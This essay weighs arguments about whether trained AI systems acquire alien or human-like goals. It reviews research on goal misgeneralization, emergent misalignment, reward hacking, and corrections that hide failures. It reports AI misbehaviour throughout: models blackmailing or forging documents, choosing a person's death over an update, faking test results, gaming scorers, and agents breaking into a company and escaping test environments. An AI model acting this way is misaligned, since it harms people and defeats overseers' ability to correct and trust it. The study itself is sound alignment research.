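In 2021 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, asked Yudkowsky for evidence of this kind in written conversations that MIRI published. They were discussing more than evolution. Yudkowsky held that his expectations about powerful AI followed from a deep theory of how minds pursue goals, based on *expected utility*. An action's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Ngo replied that if the theory were so fundamental, it should have made successful predictions in advance or applied where nobody had expected it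 to.

Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong way to judge a deep theory and gave addition as another example of one. Readers who sided with him mentioned thermodynamics. If an inventor demonstrates an engine more efficient than the theory allows, a physicist will look for a hidden energy source before doubting the theory.

Both examples are weaker than they seem. Physicists trust thermodynamics because it has passed many tests it could have failed. And a theory can be true without applying to the case at hand. For example, one litre of water mixed with one litre of alcohol makes slightly less than two litres. Arithmetic is still true, but relying on it alone gives the wrong volume. Expected utility theory could be equally sound and still describe poorly what training produces.

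The alignment researcher John Wentworth predicted that when an organism seems to waste resources, biologists who look closely should usually find that it is doing something useful they had missed. He added that finding nothing useful would count heavily against the theory. Like Le Verrier's response to the path of Uranus, this prediction gives researchers a specific place to look. It could also turn into the habit that Gould and Lewontin criticised, unless someone decides beforehand how long biologists should search before counting a case as a failure. Even if the prediction succeeded, the evidence would be about organisms, and extending the theory to AI would need separate support.

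Another reader wanted critics to name a particular difference between evolution and AI and show that it undermines a particular conclusion. Some critics have done this by pointing to the genome's small size. But Ngo thought the demand put the burden of proof in the wrong place. People have proposed equally deep links between advanced AI and capitalism, symbolic logic, or cultural evolution, and outsiders cannot accept every one by default until somebody refutes it. Supporters can also reinterpret objections to fit such theories. For example, someone who sees advanced AI as the next stage of capitalism could treat human extinction as further proof of how destructive capitalism is.

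Ngo was asking what other people should believe if they lack the time or ability to acquire Yudkowsky's intuitions, not asking Yudkowsky to abandon them. For those people, a record of risky predictions is one of the few ways to check the intuitions.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

In November 2025 Barnett and colleagues made a stronger criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that a theory of deep learning is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about hostile superintelligences and none about earlier systems, though they accept that nobody can demand evidence from a superintelligence that does not yet exist. They found that the book's main chapter on AI motives contains an invented conversation between two aliens, about 800 words long, and more than 1,400 words about a fictional company, but practically no research on real models.

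Yudkowsky and Soares list misbehaviour by real models in the book's online supplement and argue that a theory of "alien drives" would lead people to expect it. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all of these things, so the list fits a theory of "human drives" better. S.K., who annotated their essay on LessWrong, replies that GPT-4o developed a fascination with spirals that is hard to explain, and that two Claude models shared it. S.K. also notes that human drives would not be reassuring, since people with ordinary drives have committed genocide.

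Model behaviour so far does little to decide between the theory that language models have human drives and the theory that they have alien ones, because nobody said beforehand what would count as alien. Humans have lied, flattered and written mystical texts about spirals, and language models learn from what humans wrote, so the "human drives" theory can explain nearly any behaviour. The "alien drives" theory can too, because a familiar act could have an unfamiliar motive. To test one against the other, both sides would have to agree, before looking at the next model, on behaviour that one theory makes much more probable than the other does.

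Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not expect models this capable to be so easy to make friendly, yet later treated this ease as compatible with their views. Defenders reply that MIRI deserves credit for taking powerful AI seriously when most people dismissed it. One reader searched MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, for predictions and found claims that an AI can earn money, be charming and prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. These claims have aged well, but like Reid's claim that planets *may* have inhabitants, they are only about what is possible, so an AI without charm would not have refuted the claim that an AI can be charming.

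MIRI's early interest in powerful AI still counts in its favour, but mainly as evidence about capabilities. Many physicists who correctly expected the Higgs boson also expected partner particles that no experiment has found. Being right about one claim gives limited support to another that rests on different assumptions.

A more direct reply to the charge is that a claim can be hard to test without being empty. "A superintelligent AI trained by present methods would kill everyone" rules out a world in which people build one and survive. The difficulty in testing it is practical, as it was for claims about life on Saturn in 1785. This reply works if "unfalsifiable" means having no content, but it does not explain how anyone could be highly confident in the claim. Hawking's prediction is also untested, but he derived it from theories that had passed severe tests, whereas the book's prediction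 relies on a much less certain account of how training shapes goals.

Some defenders add that if nobody can test whether superintelligence would be fatal, nobody can test whether it would be safe either. Other readers object that a claim can be unfalsifiable even when its denial is falsifiable. For example, waiting can never refute the claim that an event will happen some day, but the event would refute the claim that it never will. This objection applies to a prediction of disaster with no date or conditions, but not to the book's conditional claim. Although nobody would survive to record a fatal result, building the system would determine which side was right.

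The defenders' point therefore holds for the book's claim, but it gives no reason to prefer that claim to its rival. S.K. argues that even a 20 per cent chance of genocide would be too high, which is a reason for caution whether or not the defenders win this argument. This is a judgement about acceptable risk, and a person can accept it without thinking disaster likely.

### The first attempt that has to succeed

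The most important reply is that the good behaviour of present systems is weak evidence of how an AI would behave once it could overpower its developers. Soares compares an AI developer with a country considering making a man called Bob its dictator. The citizens first let him play dictator in his own town to see whether he abuses the role. Bob knows that his neighbours can still beat him up or deny him the job, so they learn little from his restraint about what he would do with an army. Similarly, such an AI would face a choice that no earlier test had offered, and the developers' theory of its motives would have to be right the first time.

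Barnett and colleagues dispute the sharp line between before and after. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but too weak to conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, where developers could correct problems as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5, by releasing models, watching for faults and fixing them.

Soares's other example shows that the disagreement depends on whether an error can be detected while it is still small. Newton's laws passed a thousand tests, he writes, and would still fail for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. But the error grows gradually: Newton's formula for momentum is about half a per cent too low at a tenth of the speed of light, 13 per cent too low at half, and 56 per cent too low at nine tenths. Someone who increased the speed in stages and measured carefully would discover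 the error long before it became large.

The middle range will provide warnings if an AI's misconduct grows with its opportunities in this way, but it may provide none if the AI behaves well until it expects to succeed, however slowly capabilities advance. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with dragons that people try to enslave, which would turn on their masters once fully grown, however slowly they grew. As Barnett and colleagues say, an invented animal is no evidence about real machines. The dragons do illustrate the possibility, though, and developers could look for it by giving systems real but limited chances to misbehave, since Bob's restraint would be stronger evidence if he had been an actual mayor with access to the town's money.

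Barnett and colleagues think the theory most naturally predicts that people would catch present models plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. S.K. replies that no known model could survive without people or take over, so it would gain nothing by trying. That is a reasonable answer about takeover attempts, but anyone who defends the theory this way can't also count the absence of such attempts as evidence for it.

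Yudkowsky and Soares also discount good behaviour because developers train a model until it sounds friendly, so its friendliness reveals little about its motives. Barnett and colleagues compare this with suspecting a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The colleague could be planning to poison everybody, but nobody takes that possibility seriously without specific evidence. Barnett and colleagues are right that listing possible motives does not make the bad ones probable. But people know far more about how rarely colleagues poison one another than they do about models' motives, and nobody trained the colleague to bring cookies the way developers train a model to sound friendly.

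Yudkowsky and Soares can treat good behaviour as weaker evidence than bad, but they cannot count bad behaviour in favour of their theory and give good behaviour no weight. Suppose the chance of serious misbehaviour in today's models is 50 per cent if their theory is right and 10 per cent if its rival is. Seeing misbehaviour would multiply the odds in the theory's favour by 5, and seeing none would multiply them by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. One reader doubted that the incidents they cite matter to them, since they would presumably have believed the same thing if none had occurred. If so, the incidents are illustrations, and the theory has to rest on its other arguments.

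## What experiments on trained models show

An experiment usually tests a theory better than a collection of incidents does, because researchers can choose conditions in which rival theories predict different results. The main rival to the evolution argument is the view that AI systems largely learn what their data and rewards reinforce, or, as Barnett and colleagues write, "You do get what you train for."

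The evolution argument leads to three claims that researchers can test on current systems. The table compares each claim with what this *absorption view* predicts.

| Claim | Evolution argument | Absorption view |
|---|---|---|
| *proxy* | When conditions change, a trained system pursues something that merely accompanied the reward. | This happens only where training never separated the two. |
| *surprise* | Nobody can foresee which proxy it will be. | Someone who knows the data and the model well can foresee it. |
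| *persistence* | Correcting the training leaves the problem in place or moves it elsewhere. | The correction works and carries over to new situations. |

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the surprise claim in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was ...*, a page of their book's online supplement. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red might have acquired a preference for smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, since any of these would get the barn painted. Most likely it would have acquired a mixture of many such preferences.

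### An agent that ran past the coin

The clearest evidence for the proxy claim comes from a simple video game called CoinRun. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play it. The player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "run right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the trained agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

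To separate a wrong goal from plain incompetence, the group compared two explanations of the path $\tau$ that a system takes:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left-hand sum averages, over many possible goals $R$, how probable the path would be for a system pursuing that goal. The right-hand sum does the same for fixed rules $d$ that involve no goal, and $\eta$ is the weight each goal or rule has beforehand. A system has learned a wrong goal if it earns little reward and the left-hand sum is larger. The group calculated both sums for a small grid maze. The probability that the system was pursuing a goal was above 99.9 per cent for a path that led to the goal's old position, and about 7 per cent for a path that got stuck when the starting point moved.

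An agent that runs right sometimes hits the coin by accident, so its success rate has to be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the agent trained on 100,000 levels. It got the misplaced coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. Even if coin-seeking explained the whole difference and always succeeded, the agent would have sought the coin in only about 8 per cent of levels. The difference may instead come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

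The coin also lay next to a wall during training, so "go to the wall" was a proxy that fitted the training, as "run right" was. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent kept moving right, through the wall, all 114 times it reached it. But the *critic*, a part of the system that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest values just before the wall. Two parts of the same system had therefore learned different proxies from the same rewards.

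In another test, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape, so the result supports the surprise claim.

The group proposed that a network tends to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that it achieves more often, and compared these proxies with the human desires for food and love. One of their games fits this idea. An agent earned rewards only for opening chests, but it needed a key for each, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the group instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

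These games show that a trained system can skilfully pursue a proxy, but they don't settle which of the two views is right. Training had not clearly separated the proxy from the reward in any of them, and in that case a system could pursue a proxy even if the absorption view is right.

### Moving the coin during training

The two views disagree about what happens when training separates the proxy from the reward. Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels, and doing this in 2 per cent of levels was enough to improve the results greatly. The 2023 figures suggest that running right misses about 45 per cent of randomly placed coins. If so, it failed in fewer than 1 per cent of the training levels in the 2 per cent condition.

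The correction also carried over to new positions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level could find them anywhere in the level. This counts against the persistence claim, at least for a small system and a proxy the researchers already knew about. Natural selection never corrected the human taste for sweetness in this way.

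In a less encouraging maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then trained others with the cheese placed randomly in a region around that corner. Going to the corner no longer always worked during training, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Proponents of the absorption view therefore need to specify how much contrary evidence a correction requires, and results from the two games suggest very different amounts.

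### Misconduct that spreads

Unlike these agents, large language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing before anyone rewards them for a task. Engineers often then *fine-tune* such a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

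Betley's group made the discovery by accident, which supports the surprise claim. The discovery also counts against a simple version of the absorption view, since nobody had trained the model to recommend violence. But the unexpected behaviour was not random, because training on one kind of harmful answer led to other kinds that human writing often attributes to the same sort of character.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less competent, and a confused answer can look like a malicious one. Domingues and colleagues tried to rule this out by fine-tuning eight open models on 13 data sets and testing them with 3,202 items on eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data and measured competence separately. For 12 of the data sets, they also trained a control model on the same questions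 with good answers. The controls showed almost no misconduct, so the harmful answers in the training data caused it, rather than the fine-tuning itself or the test questions.

Two models with the same overall rate of misconduct could still misbehave in quite different ways. But the group trained each combination only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Training data can cause emergent misalignment without containing harmful answers. Other researchers have produced it by training models to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A developer checking this data for dangerous content would probably have approved it.

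### Predicting where it spreads

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, challenge the idea that this spread is unpredictable. They studied a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for each of 822 test questions lay from the average for the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, another AI model scored how evil the answers were. Questions closer to the fine-tuning data tended to get more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil score across 12 combinations of model and data. The models showed almost no such pattern before fine-tuning.

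The figure may overstate how well anyone could predict a single answer. The group sorted the questions by distance and averaged the scores in bins of up to 20, and averaging removes much of the variation between individual questions. If the correlation among single questions is $r$ and the remaining variation is independent, the correlation among averages of 20 is about

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/20}}$$

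A weak correlation of −0.23 would therefore become −0.73. The group also reported the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest, although many other layers showed the pattern too.

The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as code instead of advice, the rate of misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier findings that models fine-tuned separately on bad advice undergo similar internal changes, and that altering these changes alters the models' behaviour. Li and colleagues found the same similarity between models trained on medical and financial advice, but almost none between a model trained on medical advice and one trained on insecure code. The difference in format may explain this disagreement about the mechanism.

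In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also used activations from before fine-tuning to predict how models would behave afterwards. They varied the training schedule too, but found no run that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. So the spread is more regular than the first reports suggested, and to that extent the absorption view is right.

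The surprise claim still holds in a narrower form, because these predictions require access to the model's internal activations and researchers made them only after they knew that misconduct can spread. In a stricter test, researchers would choose the layer and the method in advance and predict which kinds of misconduct would follow from a new type of data.

### Changing what the reward means

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the task the developers intended, for example by making a program stop before its tests can fail. It is not goal misgeneralization, because the training signal itself is wrong and the model has learned the behavior that was rewarded. What else the model learns is more informative than the hacking itself.

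In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack programming tasks also began to reason about harmful goals and sabotage safety research. The group greatly reduced this spread by telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.3, and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. By the end of training, the reward-hacking models cheated almost every time. They also did worse on tests of other misconduct, including one where a trading assistant could falsely accuse a human colleague to expand its own role.

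Jose and Stastny then added an instruction stating that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models trained with it still cheated, but on the other tests they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Another group found no measurable benefit from such instructions in the models it tested, so their effect may depend on the model or the set-up.

Where the remedy works, it reveals an important difference between training and natural selection. Both groups of models were rewarded in the same way for the same kind of cheating, but one sentence made them generalise differently. A theory that predicts a system's goals from its rewards alone cannot explain this. The absorption view can, if it includes what the model has learned from human writing, where cheating is much stronger evidence of someone's character when it is done without permission.

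Another experiment, by Jose and Stastny, counts against that view. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then defended this opinion when asked directly and in debates, but after it learned to hack, it behaved worse than hacking models that had not seen the documents. On a misconduct scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had no effect, the probability that those four runs would have the four highest scores is 1 in 126, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

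In a control experiment, documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions, and models that learned to hack also adopted those opinions, as intended. Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association but have trouble overriding an existing one. If so, developers cannot rely on a model's stated opinions to predict how it will respond to further training.

### Correcting ten known failures

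*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the largest test of the persistence claim. It covers ten common failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion instead of sticking to the truth). AI agents searched for ways to correct each failure by retraining a small open model. An agent could try many methods, each with about half an hour of training, and saw only the resulting scores on three to five public tests.

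The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

A model whose score rose from 60 to 72 out of 100 would have closed 0.3 of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is low when any one share is close to zero. For example, closing 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01 of the gap on three tests gives an ordinary average of 0.34 but a geometric mean of 0.14.

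For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's results on a test that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and they mostly carried over to simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure. But when the agents worked with only one test, the improvement did not generalise. This resembles CoinRun, where an agent did not learn to look for the coin until the coin's position varied.

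The strong version of the persistence claim therefore fails for these ten problems. A weaker version still holds, because the corrections reduced the failures without eliminating them. In two sets of runs on sycophancy, for example, the full system closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. Chen and colleagues warn that their methods may cause harm they did not measure.

The agents that did the correcting had a related fault. Monitoring caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

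Domingues and colleagues report that existing corrections for emergent misalignment also reduce it without removing it completely. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that some corrections only hide it, so that the model passes the standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt contains certain cues. An evolution theorist could fairly count this as a problem that moved elsewhere. To explain it, defenders of the absorption view would have to show that the correction never covered those cues.

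### Alien drives or human ones

Yudkowsky and Soares draw their evidence for "alien drives" mainly from the incidents in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*. Barnett and colleagues, who see human drives in all of them, add that such behaviour is rare. The list has six items, and most of them have a possible source in what the models learned:

| Misbehaviour | Possible source |
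|---|---|
| In tests, an early version of Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail and forged legal documents. | accounts of people doing the same |
| In an imaginary scenario, nine of ten models chose to let a person die rather than undergo an update. | stories about machines that defend themselves |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked results in programming tasks. | rewards for passing tests |
| Grok made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler". | antisemitic writing |
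| ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update. | rewards for pleasing users |
| Chatbots encouraged users' delusions. | rewards for pleasing users |

The explanations in the right-hand column are just-so stories. Each one fits, but testing it would require removing the suspected source, retraining the model and checking whether the behaviour disappeared.

Barnett and colleagues claim both that models behave like humans and that developers get what they train for, but the cases do not support the two claims equally. Grok's outburst was recognisably human, but presumably nobody at xAI, the company that makes Grok, wanted it. It supports the second claim only if "what you train for" includes everything in the training text, which makes the claim much less reassuring.

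Other behaviour is harder to call human. Yudkowsky and Soares mention conversations between language models that turn into strange gibberish, and clumsy prose by GPT-5 that other models rate as delightful but few people like. A model could have acquired this taste from rewards if other models graded its writing. The taste would then be unlike a human one but still a result of training. The CoinRun agents are a simpler example, since they weren't trained on text and their tendency to run right came entirely from the game.

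Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the strange output that models produce when given prompts designed to make them break their rules. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is no reason to expect a future superintelligence to receive inputs chosen to make it fail. That is a fair objection to treating such prompts as typical, but new situations can also expose faults without being designed to.

The delusions are the strongest of the six cases. ChatGPT has encouraged psychotic people in long conversations even though it can explain that doing so is harmful, so ignorance does not explain the behaviour. The behaviour is not evidence of an alien drive, since people also act against principles they sincerely state. It is consistent with the finding in *Shallow Beliefs* that a model's opinions are a poor guide to its behaviour.

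Good behaviours may also come together, as a hopeful counterpart to emergent misalignment. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a language model changes easily between characters, or "masks", and that the drives that select the mask matter more than any one mask. Li and colleagues found that how evil a fine-tuned model's answers were depended on how close the question was to the training data, but the answers of a model that was simply instructed to be evil showed no such trend. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't seem to replace one complete mask with another, which is a problem for any argument, hopeful or not, that assumes it does.

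### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the automated scorer worked, not stealing answers. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to pass anyway.

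A high score is a proxy for the skill the test was supposed to measure, so the incident fits the proxy claim. It fits the absorption view equally well if training had rewarded agents for passing tests by any means. Some agents also sacrificed their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, and METR describes the agents as generally inclined to help their "peers". A reward for each agent's own result does not obviously explain this, but human writing about teamwork might, or training that rewarded agents for working together.

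METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose during training, and it could not question the main model involved. It also relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long records. The incident therefore does not show which explanation is correct. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. It wants outside experts to be able to run the models and analyse the training data, which could show whether a learned proxy or a badly chosen reward caused the behaviour.

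### How far the results reach

An experiment on a present model is evidence about a later one only if both depend on the same causes, as with the gas that physicists study in place of a black hole. Gradient descent and human writing are two such causes, as long as developers keep using them. Chen and colleagues offer some direct evidence from two models that differ only slightly in capability. They had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on a test of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. The early version had already received some relevant training, so its score was not due to the examples alone.

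Yudkowsky and Soares caution against assuming that lessons from language models will apply to superintelligence, because AI systems may redesign themselves or a new method may replace present ones. This caution applies equally to the encouraging results of the correction experiments and to the six cases of misbehaviour.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that a system with alien motives might still be reliable enough outside its training, but that depending on this for systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

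A more immediate uncertainty is whether corrections last. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Jose and Stastny describe earlier work in which the effects of training on documents about good AI behaviour often did not survive such training. Researchers could correct a model's known failures, train it for a long time on unrelated work, and then test it on conflicts that the correction did not cover. The absorption view predicts that most of the improvement would remain unless the later rewards reinforced different behaviour, while the persistence claim predicts that much of it would disappear or that new failures would replace the old ones.
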